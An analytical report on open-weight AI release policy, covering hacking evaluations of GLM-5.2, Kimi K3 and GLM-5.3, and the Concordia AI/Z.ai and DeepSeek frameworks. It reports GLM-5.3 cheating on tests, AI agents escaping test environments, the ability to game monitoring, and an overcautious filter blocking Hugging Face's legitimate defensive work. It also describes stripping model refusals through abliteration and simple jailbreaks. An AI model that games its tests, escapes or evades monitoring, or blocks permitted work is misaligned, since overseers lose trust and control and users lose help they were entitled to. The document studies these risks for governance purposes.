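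The most useful evidence would be test results for the models that companies keep closed. If Meta fine-tuned Muse Spark 1.3 in biology and hacking and still rated it Moderate, Meta would have no reason under its framework to withhold the weights, and keeping them closed would look like a commercial decision. If the model reached High, the framework would require Meta to withhold it, even if doing so also protected sales.

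Outsiders can also look for evidence of a safety ceiling in how a company treats models that no longer earn anything. A company concerned only with revenue should be willing to publish such a model as soon as it has a replacement, whereas one that applies a safety ceiling should keep the model closed if it is dangerous and be able to name the test it failed. None of the releases from Meta, xAI or Google has yet provided a case of a model withheld in this way.

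## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: evidence from published models

Meta, xAI and Google kept their strongest models closed, so their releases provide little evidence of what happens when a developer publishes weights close to the frontier. Two Chinese companies published such weights in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3, whose release contributed to a policy dispute in Washington. British and American government institutes tested both models for hacking ability, which makes them the best-documented cases so far.

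### The two models

Z.ai, a company founded in Beijing, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, downloaded them and ran a compressed version of the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 is too large for an ordinary computer, and CAISI used data-centre processors for its tests.

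*Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times that of Muse Spark Open. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. TechInformed confirmed that the company had released them under a custom licence.

Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in general ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the August scores on an index of nine practical tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 53, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

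### How far GLM-5.2 trails in hacking

The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), another government body. It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short exercises, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking weak encryption. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited a specialist with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each exercise.

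The other kind of test was the "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The main range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, was five months behind on the exercises. On the network, it did worse than a mid-range Anthropic model released seven months earlier. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

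The network result is the weaker evidence, because the institute has fewer networks than exercises. A model that gets stuck may lack a particular hacking skill, or it may lose track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier to attack than a well-run company's systems. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly.

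AISI warns against extending these results to other capabilities, because it tested only hacking. This matters for any release rule that also covers biology, since an open model that is four months behind in hacking could be much further behind in designing pathogens, or not behind at all.

The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro, although repetition helps only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried about this fall in price as well as GLM-5.2's skills.

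### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI estimated the lag in general ability with its Capabilities Index. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. That looks much like the British result, but the two institutions measured different things:

| Source | What it compared | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking exercises | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
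| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Several hacking benchmarks combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | Best available each day | 4 months on average |

The British institute and Epoch also count the months differently. Suppose a company launches closed model A in January and a clearly better model B in March, and someone publishes an open model as good as A in June. The British institute would count from A's launch and report a lag of five months. Epoch would count from the last day A was the best model and report three months in June. But Epoch recalculates the lag every day, so its figure would reach five months in August if nobody had published a better open model.

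Epoch is also fairly generous about what counts as catching up. Its scores are uncertain, so it recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model has caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher best-estimate score, the average lag would be six months. The size of the gap also supports a lag of about six months. The best open model was on average eight index points behind, which is 6.4 months of progress at the recent pace of about 15 points a year.

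The two institutions even disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap has grown slightly by its measure. The British institute found that the gap had shrunk. Both could be right, since a company can train a model specifically for programming and hacking. Epoch's period also ended before GLM-5.2 came out.

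Epoch AI thinks this estimate may understate the true lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, compared with 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a private programming test, the scores were 41.7% and 80.1%. Part of the contrast arises because both models scored near full marks on GPQA Diamond, which left little room for a difference. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had described its coding ability as roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

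All of these figures are well under the 12-month delay in the worked example with Epoch's index, so that relative criterion would limit a developer to releasing models less capable than the best open ones already available. A rule that instead allows any model that adds little to existing open models would now permit releases only about half a year behind the frontier.

### Kimi K3 and the next GLM

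The two government institutes examined Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. On the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which is based on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model receives the flawed software and must write a program that exploits the flaw, earning partial credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

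Kimi K3 did, however, complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models managed six or seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to over 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker making 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success. On a live network, repeated failures would risk discovery. TechInformed also cautions that the result does not show how reliably Kimi K3 could attack real companies.

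All these lags describe how long open models took to match past closed models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would match them as quickly. GLM-5.3 provided an answer in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks because of its hacking ability. Z.ai later adopted a written framework for such decisions.

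Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their results are specific enough for others to check. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview built 56 in 410. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

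On this one test, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview within about five months. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In another Anthropic experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known Chrome flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of human attention and about $20, so users have less time than before to install updates before known flaws can be exploited.

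*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks, but it broke its instructions in separate evaluations. High scores from this model need checking because a model that gets an answer by breaking a test's rules may lack the skill the test was meant to measure.

### What the models refuse

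GLM-5.2 has some trained refusals, and two organisations disagree about how much they block. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and "dual-use" biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, and the article contrasts this with Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability.

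SaferAI accessed GLM-5.2 through a hosted API instead of running the weights itself, so its results depend on how that service set up the model. This is a minor limitation for the refusal results, since a hosting company is more likely to add restrictions than to remove them, and a downloaded copy would probably be just as compliant. The ability scores are less certain because a service may compress a model or limit how long it can work on a problem.

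CAISI found more resistance when it tested the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2. The model refused most of thirty requests for hacking help that had a clearly malicious purpose, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which stated no malicious purpose.

That difference probably explains much of the disagreement with SaferAI. GLM-5.2 seems to react less to the work itself than to stated intentions, which a criminal has no reason to reveal. In biology, it answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. The American test recorded only how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct, so it is not evidence for SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 is nearly as able in biology as the leading closed models.

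Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent any of its hacking attempts in the joint evaluation. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against the protected versions of Claude.

The institutes switched off the closed models' filters when they compared hacking skill. That was the right way to compare ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. For someone without special access, an open model that is four months behind but does whatever it is asked may be a better hacking tool than the strongest closed model.

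None of the government tests tried to measure worst-case misuse, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This matters little for hacking, because the model refused almost nothing in the practical tasks. But it did refuse some biology questions, so a copy modified to remove refusals could be considerably more helpful in biology than the version tested.

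### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The willingness that worries the testers was useful to Hugging Face. In July 2026, its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to respond to the OpenAI agents' attack after a closed model's safeguards had blocked the work. GLM-5.2 had been public for only about a month.

A filter would make this mistake because defenders have to examine an attacker's commands and code, and ask what they do, to understand an attack. Those requests contain plenty of the hacking material the filter is designed to detect, and the filter can't verify who sent them.

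The example is good evidence that strict safeguards can hinder legitimate security work, and that an open model can be the quickest way around the problem. It is a little weaker as an argument for publishing weights. Hugging Face earns its money from open models, and it is the source of the account. A closed developer could also meet the same need by approving security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But such a programme only helps organisations that join before they are attacked, and small or foreign companies may struggle to get in, whereas anyone with the hardware could have used GLM-5.2 that day.

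### Can a developer build protection into the weights?

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer could try to make a model that never had the dangerous knowledge. The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a program to choose which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

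The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous subjects and performed no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining and, by the researchers' measure, withstood over ten times as much of it as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training.

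This is the most encouraging result so far for anyone who wants to publish weights safely, but it has limits. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in the experiment, and a model of that size might infer the missing facts from the general biology it has learned. The attack was also cheap compared with those OpenAI considered in its gpt-oss tests, where it assumed an attacker with millions of dollars for computing. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

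OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, probably because it left too much of the material in. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, a model can still learn it from five hundred. Filtering seems to work only when it removes nearly everything on a subject, so someone has to define the subject precisely.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested a more precise filter, which removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. It used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The filter reduced the unwanted skill as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other skills, and it worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model was about as good with medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. If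 the pattern continues at the scale of GLM-5.2, size would be less of an obstacle than it appears, but the models tested were far smaller.

Filtering training data works less well for hacking than for biology. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents and that most customers don't need. Hacking draws on the same understanding of software as programming does, and a model learns it from ordinary code, bug reports and manuals that a developer needs to keep.

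Prompts that supply filtered-out facts are also a much bigger problem in hacking. An attacker usually has the target software and can give it to the model. In ExploitBench, the model even receives the patch for each flaw, which reveals where the flaw is. The test measures skill in using that information, and no filter on facts can remove that skill. A model can also run its code, see what fails and try again within seconds, so it can make up for a good deal of missing knowledge. A laboratory experiment, by contrast, may take days to show that something went wrong.

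For now, a developer that wants to publish a model could plausibly reduce its biological risk by filtering, as long as it confirms the result with adversarial fine-tuning. It has no comparable method for hacking, so the decision to publish depends almost entirely on how capable the model is.

### Measured capability and observed harm

There is strong evidence that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 can do parts of a cyberattack. Government institutes in two countries tested them, and both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of the same closed model. There is much weaker evidence that anyone has used either model to cause serious harm. The institutes ran all their tests in simulations or on software set up for the purpose, and neither reports a real attack that used one of these models. Anthropic also ran its experiments with GLM-5.3 in isolated systems. The Hugging Face break-in was a real attack,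 but the attackers were agents running on closed models.

People modify open models to remove their safeguards, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* found thousands of these versions on Hugging Face. So the altered models are easy to get, but download counts don't show how many of the people downloading them are criminals. Many are presumably researchers, hobbyists or users annoyed by needless refusals.

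The lack of documented harm is some evidence that the danger is smaller than the test scores suggest. Attackers may lack the hardware or the patience, or their existing methods may work well enough. This evidence is weak because the models have been public for only a few months and their developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies. An exploit a criminal builds with GLM-5.2 may also look like one a person wrote.

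Even a confirmed case would not establish the marginal risk of publication. Investigators would need to know which model the attacker used and what it contributed, and they can usually find this out only by seizing the attacker's machines.

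## The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework for open-weight risk

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because the model was so good at hacking, and three months later it published a general framework for such decisions. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Five of the eight contributors came from Concordia. Tse and colleagues present the framework as a companion to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had written for frontier models in general.

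Many precautions in the parent framework assume that the developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its users or withdraw it. In the companion, Tse's group identifies the precautions that fail once the weights are public and suggests substitutes. The companion covers only open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, so it does not apply to most published models.

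### Red lines and yellow lines

A red line is an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a red line. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safety and security measures. If it crosses a red line, the developer suspends or postpones the release. The parent framework has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

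The framework applies the same red lines to open-weight and hosted models but changes the margin of safety, which is the distance between a model's assessed risk and the red line. A hosted model can have more dangerous capabilities than an open-weight one before it reaches the limit, because filters and account bans reduce some of the risk, and those protections are lost when the weights are published.

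### The four dimensions

To set the margin, the developer considers four things:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, for what purpose and under whose oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and flaws in the model itself.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible when nothing restrains it.
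- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory had already used the first three in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Together, these three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. The dimensions don't have separate thresholds, because Tse's group wants developers to make one overall judgement.

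The framework divides threat sources into four kinds of user. Ordinary users rely on published tricks to get around refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's original developer. The operator of a hosted service can try to exclude some of these users, but all four kinds can download open weights.

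The developer has to estimate what capabilities the best-resourced actors could get out of the weights. Z.ai's own models show how demanding this standard is. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from later training. That training more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai found that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so another company with similar resources could plausibly have made the same improvement. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 should therefore have revealed hacking ability close to GLM-5.3's, which Z.ai itself had not foreseen.

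### One browser exploit, hosted and downloaded

Tse and colleagues give no worked example of misuse, but GLM-5.3's hacking ability suggests one. Kumari reports that in a session with Anthropic's researchers, the model found several previously unknown flaws in the part of a browser that runs code from web pages. It combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Suppose criminals want to use a model with this skill to steal patient records from hospitals and demand a ransom.

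If the model is available only as a hosted service, the criminals need an account, and their requests pass through the company's filters. The company can ban them or restrict this kind of work to registered organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their best hacking models this way, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

If criminals can download the model, none of these controls applies, and its refusals won't delay them for long. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals with a method called abliteration, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Criminals who can't do this themselves can use a copy that someone else has altered.

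Some invented numbers show how this changes the decision. Suppose 100 criminal groups would try the attack in a year, each group that gets a working exploit breaks into one hospital, and the country's hospitals can cope with 20 break-ins a year. If the hosted service stops 90 of the groups, there are 10 break-ins and the risk is acceptable. If all 100 groups can download the model, there are 100 break-ins and the risk is unacceptable.

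The download would be acceptable if the model were weak enough that only one group in five got an exploit from it, which is why an open-weight model needs a lower capability limit. The download would also be acceptable if the model were just as capable as before but better defences stopped 80 of the 100 attacks.

Publishing weights can improve defences, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against the agents that attacked the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI considers this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week. Faster defences help hospitals only if they install them.

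Resilience also differs between countries. Tse's group ties the threshold to the resilience of "the receiving society", but anyone in the world can download published weights. A developer could set the threshold for the least prepared country, which would rule out many releases, or for its own country, which would leave less prepared countries with the extra risk. The framework doesn't settle which choice is right.

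### How much testing a model needs

The amount of scrutiny depends on how a model compares with the best closed models:

| Compared with the closed frontier | Testing before release | Outside audit | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | The most intensive | Required | Continuous |
| About level | Standard protocols and shared safety guidance | Not specified | Not specified |
| Well below | Simplified | Not specified; the community and industry govern themselves | Not specified |

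The grades don't cover a model that is slightly behind. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, which could count as either level or well below. It is also unclear how much a simplified evaluation can leave out, because elsewhere Tse's group says worst-case testing after adversarial fine-tuning is necessary for open-weight release and makes no exception for weaker models.

Using closed models as the baseline creates a bigger problem. The grades are supposed to reflect marginal risk, but criminals can't freely use a closed model that refuses to help them or is available only to vetted companies. If the best open model can't build exploits and the best closed one can, an open model halfway between them could greatly increase what criminals can do, yet it might get only light scrutiny. Like other relative criteria, the grades also become more lenient as the frontier advances. The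 red lines should prevent the worst results, provided the lighter tests can detect when a model crosses one.

Continuous monitoring in the ordinary sense is impossible even under the strictest grade, because nobody can watch downloaded copies. A developer can look for abuse of similar hosted models, examine altered versions that people post publicly, and share incident reports with other companies. These methods would miss a criminal who downloads the weights and never posts anything.

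### Three zones for the release decision

After testing, the developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can fully publish a green-zone model, but only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after users maliciously fine-tune it. If the model is in the red zone, the developer suspends its release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others limit the damage.

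The yellow zone allows a restricted or gradual release. The developer might offer a hosted version while it evaluates the weights, or give the weights only to approved users. The parent framework's precautions for this zone include identity checks and limits on what users can send and receive. These would be useless if anyone could download the weights.

A staged release gives the developer time to find problems and defenders time to prepare. But if it ends in full publication, the final stage is as open as an immediate release. A yellow model should therefore become green before its developer publishes the weights, either because further work has made it safer or because defences have improved. The framework doesn't explicitly require this.

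Özcan and colleagues had proposed similar tiers in *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and reissued in February 2026. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, through an application process like the UK Biobank's for medical data. Others could use it in a controlled environment, or sandbox, without receiving the weights. A model too dangerous for any tier would not be released.

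Downloads for verified researchers are the riskiest of these restrictions, because one leak would make the weights permanently public. A sandbox avoids that risk, but researchers can do less with the model and somebody has to pay to run it.

The two proposals differ most in what the developer has to show. Özcan's group would allow publication only with credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks, and wants government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds. Tse's group lets developers weigh added risk against added benefit and accepts that they may reach different conclusions about the same model. That is more flexible, but one company can still publish a model that another would withhold, which is the problem Özcan's group wanted to solve. Neither proposal contains numerical thresholds.

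### Mitigations before, during and after release

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers do most of their risk management before releasing a model's weights, while they still control the model. This includes estimating the "safety gap", the difference in the model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. The gap tends to grow with model size, so developers should consider it before choosing how large a model to train.

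They favour filtering the training data, but caution that researchers don't yet know which material produces which capabilities. Moonshot's experience suggests this problem is serious for hacking. Colville writes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous hacking material from a model's training data, but the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark.

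Protections that developers add later in training are weaker. "Unlearning" is meant to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, but it often only hides it. Researchers have reversed the effects of some of the best unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A newer idea is to confine a dangerous skill to a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the published weights, but so far researchers have shown this only in small models. Encryption that lets only authorised users run a model is also unproven on frontier models.

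A developer can publish a second model alongside the first to screen requests and answers. Anyone with the weights can switch this filter off, but it still helps a business that wants to prevent accidents in its own product.

At release, the developer chooses how to distribute the model and publishes test results and other documentation so that outsiders can check it. The developer must repeat the affected tests after any major change to the training, the tools the model can use or the form of release. GLM-5.3 supports this rule because new training on an old base model was enough to change the risk.

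After release, much of the responsibility passes to sites such as Hugging Face. They could check the identity of people who download a model, and watermarks in the weights could help trace altered copies. Both measures would deter some casual misuse. But users can remove the watermarks with some effort, and when someone uploads an altered copy, the original model's usage restrictions often disappear.

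### Who decides, and what is missing

The framework leaves the release decision to the developer. It refers to proposals for an open-source governance committee, a security assessment before release and an emergency plan, but it doesn't name anyone who must approve a release or can veto it. Meta's framework at least identifies the executive responsible. Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, outside auditors should get full access to the weights, but the developer doesn't have to follow their advice.

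Companies that adapt or host a published model are supposed to have their own safety processes. Tse's group leaves open the question of who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm. A court or regulator will probably have to decide, because each company has an interest in blaming another.

The framework's most serious weakness is its lack of numbers. Tse's group observes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and cites a United Nations panel that considers shared thresholds urgent. But the framework doesn't set any. It requires a lower capability limit for releasing a model's weights than for hosting the model, without specifying how much lower. A company willing to host a model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks could set its limit for release at 45% or at 5% and claim to follow the framework either way. Meta's 75% threshold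 on simple hacking puzzles is open to criticism, but an outsider with the model can check whether it exceeds the limit.

The framework is also voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring its recommendations and no outside body to enforce them. Z.ai helped write the recommendations and would also judge its own compliance. It might still follow them to protect its reputation, especially if it published enough about each decision for others to notice a violation.

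### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

Tse's group assesses how publishing weights affects misuse and accidents, but deliberately leaves out loss of control because it sees no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than keeping them closed. It omits "systemic" risks for the same reason and promises to add both if the evidence changes. A footnote still lists loss of control among the red lines, so a model that crosses that line should not be published. But the framework gives developers no guidance on whether open-weight models need a wider safety margin below it.

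Recent incidents partly support the omission. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes AI agents' escapes from test environments that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers reported. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closed, so a model doesn't need public weights to escape. A tendency to escape presumably comes from training, which happens before the weights are published. Publishing them could even help, because outside researchers could then examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception.

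But this argument concerns how often models misbehave, and openness could matter more for what happens after they do. A company can shut down a hosted model that starts breaking into other systems, but it cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model running on thousands of private machines.

The framework's own section on accidents also weakens the case for the omission. Tse's group warns that users who fine-tune a model on harmless data can damage its safety training, and that flaws in a popular open model, including an ability to game monitoring, can spread to many products built on it. Both seem plausible routes to losing control of a model, and the group believes openness makes both worse.

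Waiting for substantial evidence is risky here because the developer can't observe downloaded copies. For misuse, Tse's group doesn't wait for such evidence and asks developers to assume a capable attacker and test the worst case. Concordia evidently takes loss of control seriously in other work, since its monitoring platform tracks it as one of four risks across 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, although this doesn't show that open models are worse.

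The omission is hard to justify, because releasing a model's weights removes any means of stopping it if it escapes human control. That is reason enough to include the risk, even if there is no good evidence that openness makes escape more likely. Developers could at least test how a model behaves as an agent after ordinary fine-tuning and without outside monitoring.

### Has Z.ai applied the framework?

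The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which came out three months before the framework. Z.ai gave the model to vetted security partners first and published the weights after two weeks of evaluation. At launch, it also offered OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, so defenders could benefit before the weights were public. A Concordia researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

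Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 by screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy, and Fasano and colleagues easily got around the refusals. Two weeks was also a short head start for defenders, who had about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of comparable open weights.

Z.ai treated the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash differently. After an anonymous public trial under the name Ox Alpha, it released the weights as soon as it identified the model as its own, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Flash later built a Chrome exploit for about $20 in Anthropic's experiment. Under the framework, Z.ai should have estimated what attackers could do with Flash before publishing it, whatever its size.

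The first chance to apply the finished framework was GLM-5.4, which Z.ai launched on 23 November with immediate access for all subscribers to its coding service. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported that the API would open after a safety assessment and that Z.ai planned to release the weights "responsibly". Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it must complete "necessary safety hardening" before releasing the weights.

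This order resembles the yellow zone, where a developer can host a model while evaluating the weights. But neither report mentions the framework, a zone or a red line. The API restriction was also less strict than it sounded. Willison bought a coding subscription and found that its key let him use GLM-5.4 through an interface shared with the regular API.

Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* suggests that Z.ai may have a commercial motive. The company is already well known, so it no longer needs to give away its best model to attract attention, and safety is a respectable reason to charge for it. The delay is a disadvantage for customers such as Revolut, which had 2,000 engineers using GLM-5.3 on its own servers and can't yet do the same with GLM-5.4.

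Z.ai has not set a date for releasing GLM-5.4's weights. It had published no benchmark results when it launched the model, so outsiders couldn't tell which level of scrutiny the model needed. To show that it is applying the framework, Z.ai would have to disclose which zone the model falls into, how it performed in tests after adversarial fine-tuning, and what still has to change before the weights are released.

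## DeepSeek's three levels for publishing weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that anyone could download, alter and use commercially. On 3 December 2026, ten days after Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without its weights, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, its term for the large-scale harm that very capable models could cause. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account. DeepSeek repeated that it intends to keep publishing weights, but it will now sort each model into one of three levels before deciding whether to release its weights. Unlike the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, DeepSeek's policy names a committee that must approve the riskier releases.

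### What DeepSeek measures

The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale by persuading or deceiving them. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. This includes cases where a model copies itself, resists changes to its goals or builds other AI systems on its own. DeepSeek's policy covers this risk, while Tse and colleagues gave developers no guidance on it.

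In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question is useful for loss of control, because a model that can deceive its users but rarely does is less worrying than one that often does. It is less useful for hacking, where the attacker decides to cause harm.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models that are available only through a controlled interface. It makes these comparisons separately in each risk area and ignores overall rankings. When DeepSeek published V4 in April 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* described the model as behind its American competitors on benchmarks. Under the new policy, that general result would not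 determine V4's level in hacking or biology.

### The three levels

| Level | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without service filters, and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
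| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented margin of safety |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates the risk that remains after it applies its safeguards and compares that risk with an outcome it considers unacceptable. At L2, it must favour safeguards that still work after release, such as filtering the training data. At L3, its default is not to publish the weights.

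If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead. It can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Switching versions is probably the easiest, since DeepSeek could publish a weaker model and keep the stronger one on its own servers.

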